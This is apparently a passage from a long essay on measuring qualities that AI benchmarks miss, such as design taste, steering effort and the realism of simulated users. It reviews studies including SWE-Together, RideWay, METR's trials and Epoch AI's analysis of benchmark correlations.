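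Designers also disagree with each other. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers made about 12,000 comparisons. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.25, which means two designers would choose the same option about 63% of the time if neither option was favoured overall. Models trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's preferences better than models trained on everyone's, even with a twentieth as many examples. A panel's ranking may therefore be a poor guide for a client with strong tastes.

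This disagreement affects how to interpret good results for model judges. In *ProductWebGen* (2026), the judge's scores for design quality correlated with those of 20 website design experts about as strongly as the experts' scores correlated with each other. That makes the judge a reasonable substitute for one more expert, but this standard is easy to meet if the experts have different tastes.

A panel that ranks first drafts doesn't test revision either. *FronTalk* (2026) has a simulated user request changes to a website over ten turns, and splits each request into statements that an evaluator can check. A request for badges showing the status of discussion threads becomes two tests: whether every thread has a badge, and whether different statuses look different. This works for specific requests, but a request like "make it feel calmer" would be harder to split up.

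The quality of the feedback probably matters too. When Deng and colleagues had models repair damaged pages, giving a model its own correct diagnosis raised the success rate by 9 to 24 percentage points. A wrong diagnosis lowered Kimi K3's success rate by 17.5 points. A client who blames the colours when the real problem is the spacing might have the same effect.

### What a usability test would find

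Suppose page B wins the designers' vote, but its "Confirm booking" button is only visible after scrolling down. Some patients fill in the date and time, see a summary and close the page, thinking they have an appointment. Designers comparing the two pages could easily miss this problem because they aren't trying to book anything.

In a usability test, an evaluator asks people to complete a task and records whether they succeed, how long they take and where they go wrong. A few participants are often enough to find a serious problem. If three in ten patients can't find the hidden button, a test with five patients has an 83% chance of including at least one who fails.

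Comparing models takes many more people. An evaluator would need about 200 people per model, each trying one page, to have a good chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. The benchmarks above instead rely on programs, model judges or people's opinions of the pages. Yet usability is less a matter of taste than style is, since the clinic's records show whether a patient made a booking. The main obstacle to testing it is the cost of finding suitable participants for each new model.

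An agent that operates the page would be much cheaper, but it might not have the same difficulties as patients. It may read the button's label in the page's code, or scroll down because most forms have a button at the end. An evaluator could test this by giving the same pages to agents and patients. If the agents failed on the pages where patients failed, the agents could do most of the testing.

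## How much steering a model needs

Steering effort is how much a user must specify, correct and supervise to get an acceptable result. Suppose the treasurer of a rowing club asks two coding agents to add a button to the club's website that exports the membership list as a spreadsheet. Agent A needs only that one-sentence request and one correction, because the phone numbers have lost their leading zeros. Agent B needs a page of instructions and four corrections, and the treasurer has to stop it when it starts rewriting the login page. If both buttons pass the same tests, the agents will get the same score on a benchmark that scores only the finished code.

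The amount of steering a model needs is roughly what Alderson meant by babysitting. It is hard to measure because it depends on the user as well as the model. Agent A might need one correction from the treasurer and five from a fussier colleague. An evaluator has to either simulate a user or study real ones, and both methods have serious problems.

### Steerability, autonomy and cost

Steerability is how precisely a model's output changes in the way a user asks, without unwanted side effects. A model can be very steerable and still need a lot of steering, if it follows the treasurer's instructions exactly but she has to specify every detail. Another model might need little steering to produce an excellent first version, but then redesign the whole page when she asks it to move the button.

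Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured steerability by asking models to rewrite texts. Programs scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. These scores place the original text, the text the user wants and the model's rewrite as three points in the same space, which gives three measures:

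steering error = distance between the requested text and the rewrite

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ size of the requested change

side effects = error in all other directions ÷ size of the actual change

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality, but the rewrite scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, because difficulty rose by a quarter less than the user wanted. The side-effect score is 0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.71, because formality rose as much as difficulty did.

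The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four attributes. Among models given a single attempt, GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, at 0.43, compared with 0.77 for random changes. Larger models were more accurate in the size of their changes but still had strong side effects. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Its error was 0.40 on requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 on requests to move them in opposite directions.

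Chang and colleagues also trained a small model to reduce its steering error on a simpler task with two attributes. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model had returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which guarantees no side effects. A benchmark that scored only side effects would therefore reward a model for leaving the text unchanged.

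All of these models are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method still works for any attribute that a program can measure. But it covers only one request and one reply, so it can't measure how many requests a user would need.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person. An agent could work alone for three hours on a spreadsheet for a treasurer and still produce the wrong one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on autonomy. They define steerability as a coding agent's ability to give people ways to control it while it works, and to respond when they do. For example, an agent might stop to ask the treasurer which file format to use, and then use that format. They propose scoring steerability by comparing what an agent does after a user intervenes with what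 the user wanted.

The amount of computation a model uses is also separate from how much steering it needs. An agent that tries ten designs on its own before showing the treasurer one uses many tokens but little of her attention.

Few well-known benchmarks score the user's side of the work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited eleven benchmarks used to assess alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. Two trained coders scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight aspects of interaction. Ten of the eleven scored 0 on user control over how the model reaches its answer. The exception, τ-bench, has an agent handle requests from a simulated customer, such as a refund or a change of flight. It scored 1 because its tasks involve tools, company policies and conversation, although it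 doesn't score the customer's control directly.

The May 2026 audit also checked whether benchmarks measure who repairs misunderstandings, which is closer to steering effort. Only one of the eleven benchmarks, Common Ground, got full marks for that. The audit did not cover SWE-bench or related benchmarks, so it can't show that nobody was measuring steering in coding. A benchmark that measures it appeared in June 2026.

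### SWE-Together: real sessions with a simulated user

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. They started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. A program kept sessions with several user messages, real code changes and an identifiable project, preferably a public and mature one. It dropped sessions in which the person had written most of the final change.
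2. A language model rejected work that nobody could reproduce on another computer, such as a task that needed private passwords or a live service.
3. An agent restored each project to its state at the time, wrote tests, and wrote instructions for a simulated user based on the original one.

Suppose the treasurer's session is one of the 109. She asked for the export button, complained about the missing zeros, and then asked for a column of joining dates. A new agent gets only her first message. After each turn, a language model playing the treasurer reads a summary of what the agent did and decides whether to speak, staying silent by default. If the agent kept the zeros, the simulated treasurer has no reason to mention them, but she should still ask for the joining dates.

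Another model then labels each of her messages. "The phone numbers have lost their zeros" is a correction, because it says that something is wrong. "Are you sure the phone numbers are right?" is a nudge, because it only implies doubt. A request for joining dates is a new requirement and doesn't count against the agent. The score is

user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

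so one correction and two nudges make 1.4.

The finished code gets a separate score. A model judge marks it against a rubric fixed before any agent attempts the task, and a run counts as solved at 0.85 or above. Wu and colleagues ran seven models twice on every task in the same harness:

| Model | Runs solved | User correction per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 74,000 | 23.3 |
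| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 29,900 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 42,000 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 41,700 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 41,600 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 49,800 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 43,400 | 36.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks and needed the fewest corrections, and MiniMax-2.7 was last on both measures. MiniMax-2.7 needed 0.79 more corrections per task than Claude Opus 4.8. Four of the other models needed between 1.53 and 1.59 corrections per task, which is too close to rank them with only two runs per task.

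The table also shows why token use is a poor proxy for steering effort. Claude Opus 4.8 needed less correction than GPT-5.5 but used about two and a half times as many tokens and took more than twice as long. The treasurer might prefer Opus if she can do something else while she waits, and GPT-5.5 if she pays for the tokens.

A score of 1.38 is an average that includes failed runs, so it isn't the number of corrections a user needs to get an acceptable result. Even Opus failed 37% of the time after all the simulated user's messages. In those runs, a real user would have to keep correcting the agent or finish the job herself. The count therefore understates the steering that every model needs, and probably understates it most for the models that fail most often. Comparing two models only on tasks that both solved would avoid this problem but leave out the hardest tasks.

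The 0.2 weight is also a judgement call. An agent that gets six nudges and no corrections scores 1.2, which is better than 1.4, although its user had to speak up twice as often. A three-word correction also counts as much as one that took the treasurer twenty minutes to work out.

The benchmark leaves out some of Alderson's babysitting. He watched the agent and interrupted it, but the simulated user can respond only after the agent finishes a turn, so it couldn't have stopped agent B from rewriting the login page. The simulated user also sees only text, not the website. Because every agent starts with the same first message, the benchmark doesn't measure how much planning or detail a user would choose to put into that message.

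### Which sessions survived

The 109 tasks are 0.97% of the original sessions. Such strict selection makes the results easier to trust on these tasks but harder to apply to others. Wu and colleagues say that the benchmark works best when the user's goals are clear, and that it covers little ambiguous or open-ended work. A user who tries out several ideas for a website before deciding what she wants may need to steer the model a lot, but she has no fixed goal to score the result against.

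The selection also removes sessions in which the user only wanted to understand code. Requests to understand code were the most common specific kind in SWE-chat, the collection that supplied 48 of the 109 tasks, and made up 18.2% of its prompts.

The judge counted the original session's code change as a solution in only 78% of the 93 tasks that had a usable one. About 35% of the rubric goals these changes missed were about process, such as explaining a change to the user, which finished code can't show. This limits every model in the same way, so it affects the solve rates more than the ranking.

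### Penalties for messages and tool calls

*SWE-Together*'s authors chose the weight of a nudge themselves. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, instead used people's preferences to set the weights in a benchmark of agents that book taxi rides in Chinese. People first did each of the 58 tasks in the agent's place, and their median numbers of messages and tool calls became the baseline. A tool call is an action such as looking up an address or requesting a price. The score for a successful booking is

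efficiency = 0.884^(extra tool calls) × 0.783^(extra messages to the user)

and a failed booking scores zero. An agent that succeeds with two extra tool calls and one extra message scores 0.884² × 0.783, or 0.61.

The two numbers come from 320 judgements of which of two successful conversations was more efficient. An extra message counted about twice as heavily as an extra tool call, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 3.0 times. That seems sensible, since the user has to read and answer a message but may never notice a search. In one conversation, the user twice told the agent to handle the details itself, but it still asked for the same address three times.

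Han and colleagues then tested the formula on new tasks. When the conversations differed in their number of messages, it predicted people's choices 90.6% of the time. It was right in all 41 pairs that differed by more than three extra messages, but in only 7 of the 12 with smaller differences. When the conversations differed only in tool calls, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. An extra search may be wasted, or it may confirm that the driver can reach the right entrance, and the number of calls doesn't show which.

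The 24 models ranked differently by efficiency than by success rate. The model with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth for efficiency. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 88.1% of runs on the new tasks, but their efficiency in those successful runs differed by 11 points.

One annotator supplied most of the preferences, and the annotators read conversations instead of taking part in them. Someone waiting in the rain for a taxi might mind a needless question much more than the annotators did. The passenger in these conversations was also GPT-4.1.

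### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Wu and colleagues tested their simulated user by showing four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the original user and one with the simulated user, and asking which user was real. In 312 judgements, the annotators picked the simulated user 46% of the time, with a 95% interval from 40.5% to 51.6%. Guessing would have given 50%, so they could not reliably tell the difference.

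This is good evidence that the messages look realistic, but weaker evidence that the simulated user speaks up at the right times. A simulated treasurer could write just like the real one and still overlook the missing zeros. A separate check found that the simulated user's messages covered about three-quarters of what the original users had asked for, so about a quarter of the original requests went missing. Coverage differed little between the coding models, which helps make the comparison fair.

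Two studies made a more direct comparison by putting people into τ-bench. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with them. When 31 language models played the same customers, the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose ones, up to 77.8% of the time.

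The simulated customers were easier to deal with. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates all at once, while a person might begin with "Hi, I need help with a return". When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent, while many simulators calmly tried another approach.

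Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only 18 retail tasks but a wider range of people. They recruited about 40 participants for most of nine groups, which differed by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect. To choose the tasks, they had the agent attempt each candidate five times with the simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent and the simulated customer were both GPT-4o.

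With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had always failed in simulation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. These errors ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, leaving an overall rate of 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation. Comparing only the averages would have made the simulator look fairly accurate.

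Chance may explain some of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that could solve a task 31% of the time would still fail all five attempts about one time in six, so some of these tasks may have been easier than five failures suggest. Chance is a poorer explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%. GPT-4o's success rate on all the retail tasks was 67.8% in simulation, so on tasks where it happened to score 60%, it should, if anything, have scored slightly higher on another try.

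The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might spend too much time on the agent's actions and too little on helping customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

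The people in both studies followed a script about somebody else's order and would not lose money if the refund went wrong. Some of their mistakes may come from reading the script carelessly, and real customers wouldn't make those mistakes about their own orders. The gap between people and simulators is real, but neither study shows exactly how customers with something at stake would behave.

Zhou and colleagues studied customer service and warn that their results may not extend to code. *SWE-Together*'s simulated users have an advantage because each one follows the record of a real person's session. But if they are as patient as the simulated customers, they will make too few corrections. The ranking of models could still be correct if every model benefits equally. To check, an evaluator could have people repeat a small sample of the tasks and see whether the ranking stays the same.

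### Breaking the simulator on purpose

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether the usual checks would detect a bad simulator. They planted ten faults in simulated users, one at a time. One fault made the user approve broken work, another made it favour a particular agent, and another gave it a different goal. They adapted the checks from four earlier studies and looked for a drop in the scores.

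The checks from *SWE-Together* caught six of the ten faults, and the measure of behaviour from the study with 451 people caught none. None of the four sets of checks caught favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers also chose the faults, so the test favours their checks. The sessions involved building things such as web apps and games, which puts a measure built for customer service at a disadvantage.

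A simulated user's approval of broken work matters most when a benchmark measures steering effort. If a simulated treasurer accepts phone numbers with missing zeros, the treasurer makes no correction, and the agent seems to need no steering. Even the best of *SWE-Together*'s checks did no better than chance at telling groups of users who were lenient in this way from groups of normal ones.

*SWE-Together*'s correction count reacted strongly to the opposite fault, a simulated user who stays critical even after the agent has met the requirements. The count is therefore useful for detecting this fault, but it depends on how critical the simulated user is as well as on the agent's mistakes. Using the same simulator for every model removes much of this problem, unless the simulator is harsher on some models than on others.

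### What users do in real sessions

Session logs involve no simulation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to record their work in public projects. By September 2026 it covered more than 700 projects and 229,000 user prompts.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. When users did interrupt, it was often just after the agent had finished a plan and before it changed any code, when a correction takes the least work.

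Users pushed back in nearly half of turns, but a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions as at least half successful. Some of the pushback concerned things the user hadn't mentioned earlier. The most common kind of user, which Baumann and colleagues call the "expert nitpicker", keeps the same goal and makes a series of precise corrections. A careful developer might do the same with a good human colleague.

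The logs probably make agents look better than they are. They include a session only if the developer committed some code afterwards, so sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded all the code are missing. The average success rating of the recorded sessions was 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

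In Anthropic's own 2026 analysis of Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approvals with occasional intervention. Experienced users would therefore appear to steer less if steering were measured by approvals, but more if it were measured by interruptions.

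Baumann and colleagues did, however, find that Claude Code stopped to ask questions much less often in their logs than Anthropic had reported from its own. Their users were early adopters of a new recording tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project, so the two groups of users may simply have been different.

### Different users, same agent

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, show how much depends on the person. Twenty people used the same web agent on the same ten tasks, plus ten tasks of their own, while the researchers recorded who took each step. They sorted the participants into four styles:

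| Style | How often they stepped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent did most tasks from start to finish |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | They and the agent took turns |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They nearly always gave control back |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | They tended to finish the task themselves |

Twenty people are too few to show that there are exactly four styles, and the researchers had set their sorting program to find four groups. But the takeover style shows a weakness in any count of interventions. A user who steps in once and does the rest of the job herself has put in a lot of effort, yet her count is almost the same as that of someone who was happy to leave the agent alone.

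The participants also gave different reasons for correcting the agent, which a count of corrections would not distinguish. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was repeating steps without making progress. At other times the user had left something out, such as the brand of toothpaste she wanted, and noticed only when the agent was about to buy the wrong one.

### Why fewer corrections may not mean a better model

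Users tend to give harder tasks to better models, which can hide an improvement. Suppose the treasurer gives an old agent 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The easy tasks need one correction each and the hard ones need five, so the average is 1.8 corrections per task. A new agent averages 0.5 corrections on easy tasks and three on hard ones. She trusts it with 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, so the overall average rises to 2.5, even though the new agent needs less steering on both kinds of task.

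The mix of users can also change. Between the April and September versions of SWE-chat, the share of the agents' code that survived into finished work rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better models could explain the rise, but the number of projects also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the two figures come from different groups of people using a different mix of tools.

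Silence is even harder to interpret. If the treasurer accepts the spreadsheet without comment, she may have checked it, trusted the agent, or not opened the file. In SWE-chat, developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of it themselves. As Baumann and colleagues point out, this could mean that the code was better or that people looked at it less closely.

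Security checks on the same projects make inattention more plausible. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in work written almost entirely by agents, and 0.15 in shared work. Developers may have given agents riskier work, so the difference doesn't prove inattention, but it does suggest that evaluators should inspect what users accepted before treating their silence as a sign of quality.

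### Measuring time in METR's trials

Randomised trials can deal with some of these problems. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. It measured how long each task took, including time spent writing prompts, waiting and checking results. This measure captures much more of the steering than a count of corrections does, but it doesn't separate steering from the rest of the work.

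The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The mistaken belief remains more relevant, because it suggests that users may misjudge even whether a model saved them effort.

A follow-up reported in February 2026 suggested the opposite. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same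 reason, and AI would probably have helped most with those tasks. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

A trial that compared two models with each other would lose fewer participants, because nobody would have to give up AI. Developers would submit each task before learning which model it had been randomly assigned to, so they couldn't save the hard tasks for the model they preferred. METR-style timing would record a developer's effort until she accepted the result, and an independent reviewer would then check whether the result was acceptable. The trial would have to last long enough for developers to get used to both models, since someone who has used one model for six months will steer it more easily than a better model she has just started using.

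## Whether benchmark scores predict the qualities they leave out

A randomised trial or a panel of expert writers costs far more than a set of physics questions. If scores on the physics questions also predicted which model writes better and needs less guidance, most people choosing a model could skip the expensive tests.

Benchmark scores would predict the qualities they leave out if one general ability lay behind most of what models do. A model that got better at physics and bug fixing would then usually also get better at working out what people mean, writing letters and laying out web pages. Employers reason similarly when they hire graduates with good grades for jobs that involve no exams.

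The best defence of ordinary benchmarks is probably that scores on checkable tasks predict qualities that are hard to score, such as good prose or design, so nobody needs to measure those qualities directly. This works only if the scores correlate strongly with those qualities, and if the correlation holds among the models a user is choosing between.

### How much benchmarks have in common

Checkable benchmarks tend to agree with each other. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen of them rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation would agree on which of two random models is better about 77% of the time. The correlation was only a little higher within a subject, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than between subjects (0.68).

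Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain many scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a closely related method called principal component analysis. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. The more closely the columns rise and fall together, the more of that variation a single sum can account for.

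The best weighted sum accounted for about half of the variation. Twelve benchmarks made up 80% of its weight, with positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems. A model with a high sum is therefore good at a broad range of tasks, so Epoch AI calls the sum general capability. However, many models had no scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled those gaps with estimates based on similar cases. This may overstate how much of the variation the sum accounts for.

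The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as much of the remaining variation in scores as possible. This second sum gave positive weights to tests of agents that use computers and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. It explained barely more variation than the components that the same method finds in random numbers, and the remaining components looked like noise.

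The analysis is good evidence that scores on checkable tasks predict each other, but much weaker evidence that they predict the quality of a model's prose or design, or how much steering it needs, because none of the twelve main benchmarks measures these.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general component. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

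Whether benchmark scores predict the qualities they leave out depends on why the scores rise together. If there is one underlying ability, a model's prose should improve along with its physics even if nobody works on its prose. If developers have to improve each ability separately, scores rise together because developers work on everything that has a score, and a quality without one might get no work at all.

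Epoch AI sees slight evidence for what it calls the contingent world, in which models are good at many things because developers train them for each one. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, a pattern Epoch AI calls "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though developers might spend the money even if skills transferred well.

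Model size is another possible cause of the agreement between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed how open models performed on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. After he adjusted for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), it fell to 0.48, which is still moderate, so size explains only part of the agreement.

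A standard factor analysis of these scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of what the tasks had in common. Model size explained only about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, so Kearns's view that it is a stand-in for size seems a little too strong. When he put the scores on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, two large factors replaced the single one, with shares of 41% and 37%, whether or not the analysis included size. The number of general abilities therefore depends partly on how the analyst scales the scores.

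### One correlation from seven models

*SWE-Together* tests the defence more directly, because it measures both coding success and how much steering a model needs. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.92 between the share of runs a model solved and the corrections it needed. They conclude that stronger models need less steering.

A correlation based on seven models is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval is to convert the correlation r to another scale, on which its standard error depends only on the number of models, n:

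z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.92 runs from −0.99 to −0.54, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. This interval comes from the Fisher transformation, which converts −0.92 to a z of −1.59, with a standard error of 0.5.

The result also depends heavily on the best and worst models:

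| Models included | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | −0.92 | −0.99 to −0.54 |
| All except MiniMax-2.7, the weakest | −0.81 | −0.98 to −0.01 |
| Only those ranked second to fifth | +0.84 | −0.62 to +1.00 |

Among the four models in the middle, the ones that solved more tasks needed slightly more correction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved 58% of runs and needed 1.59 corrections per task, while GLM-5.1 solved 52% and needed 1.54. The interval includes zero and fairly strong negative values, so this doesn't show that better coders need more steering. Someone choosing among these four couldn't reliably predict from their success rates how much steering each would need.

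Even the −0.92 partly reflects how the benchmark works. Both numbers come from the same runs, and the simulated user corrects the agent when its work has faults, so an agent that fails more often will draw more corrections. A stricter test would check whether scores on a separate benchmark, such as FrontierCode, predict the corrections in *SWE-Together*.

### Why close rivals are harder to separate

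A comparison that covers several generations of models will show strong correlations between benchmark scores and qualities the benchmarks leave out, because models improve on most things from one generation to the next. Those correlations may be missing among models released in the same month. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, taller pupils know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age, but within a single class height barely predicts vocabulary.

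Epoch AI warns that how closely its benchmark results agree depends partly on the range of models covered. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a range narrow enough that rankings could differ between benchmarks.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models. Suppose too that each model's design quality, on the same scale, is its benchmark score plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. Then

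correlation = 10 ÷ √(10² + 5²) = 0.89

If a group of leading models has scores with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same relationship between benchmark scores and design quality gives a correlation of 2 ÷ √(2² + 5²), or 0.37.

By the same numbers, a model that scores 20 points higher than another is almost certain to be the better designer, but a model that scores 2 points higher has only a 61% chance of being better. The benchmark is therefore good for ruling out weak models but poor for choosing between the best two. METR's maintainers saw a real case of this with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed coding tests about equally often but differed clearly in code quality.

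### When tests of the same ability disagree

The defence also assumes that a score predicts performance on other tests of the same ability, which should be easier than predicting a different quality. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchBrowser* that a score sometimes doesn't. They built a tool that searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark collections for those relevant to a particular use. For uses that already had a dedicated test, they ranked eight models on that test and again on relevant questions from other benchmarks.

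The two rankings mostly agreed for some uses but differed sharply for others. The models that did best on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank near last on passage-completion questions about the same religion. The comparison accounted for the number of questions, so small samples don't explain the difference.

Diddee and colleagues identify three causes. The format or scoring may differ, as with the questions on Hinduism. Two tests may have the same label but measure different skills. One "puzzle" question is about how many objects on a desk are to the right of a pencil, while another comes from a person who wants help with a first crossword. Finally, one test may require a model to recall or produce something and another to apply it. For example, one may involve writing a short function and the other discussing an algorithm from a job interview.

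In the crossword example, the two questions hardly test the same ability, so a change in the ranking isn't very surprising. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to what its score will predict. The eight models were also mid-sized, and if they were close in ability, their rankings would change easily.

A benchmark may also cover an ability unevenly. A model judge rated 87% of the search tool's results relevant when the search was for tasks that involve writing a function in Python, but only 10% when the language was Go. For stories, the figures were 76% for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction. A high score for "coding" may therefore mostly measure skill in Python, and it predicts performance in Go only if that skill transfers.

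### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5

This affects the choice between two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fable, released in November 2026, costs twice as much per token and leads on most checkable tests. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the independent firm Artificial Analysis gives Fable 65 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests that the firm runs. In late October, it gave Opus 58 on a slightly earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable at High effort scored nearly the same as Opus at maximum effort, at about half the cost per task ($6.72 compared with $12.82).

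Opus keeps a small lead on two tests of professional work, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that a judge evaluates the finished work in both. He also prefers Opus for editing, where he finds it "actively better", and reserves Fable for long, complex or difficult tasks.

This could suggest that Fable wins when a program can check the answer and Opus wins when somebody has to judge it. Other judged tests don't fit that pattern:

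| Test | What the scorer does | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, requirements | Checks the work against written requirements | Ahead | Behind |
| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head | Chooses the better piece of work | 1,785 | 1,800 |
| GDPval-AA | Judges the finished work | Behind | Ahead |
| Remote Labor Index | Judges whether a client would accept the work | 41.3% | About 21% |
| AA-3D | Rates interactive 3D scenes | 1,271 | 1,202 |

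People judge the work in the Remote Labor Index, where Fable scores about twice as high as Opus. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports the AA-3D ratings, which cover 55 tasks. Fable leads Opus by 69 points in those ratings, so by the usual Elo formula it should win about 60% of their comparisons.

The type of work may matter more than the type of scorer. Many early failed submissions to the Remote Labor Index were incomplete or had corrupted files, so a model that can finish a long, difficult project has a large advantage. If two models can both finish the job, as they probably can with most editing, the result depends more on style and judgement.

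AA-Briefcase gives the clearest comparison, because the tasks stay the same and only the scoring method changes. It contains projects that would take weeks, with thousands of source files, and scores models on task completion, quality of analysis and presentation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable meets more of the written requirements, but Opus wins slightly more of the direct comparisons. Opus's 15-point lead means it should win only about 52% of them, which could easily be chance. A real difference would be consistent with the requirements leaving out something that the judge values.

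*Claude Debuts Another Opus* adds a little evidence from the previous generation, reporting that Opus 5 also beat Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase and an earlier version of GDPval-AA. But Opus 5 also scored higher than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at the time, 61 to 60, so its performance on judged work was consistent with its overall score.

A high score also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

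### Does training for scores harm other qualities?

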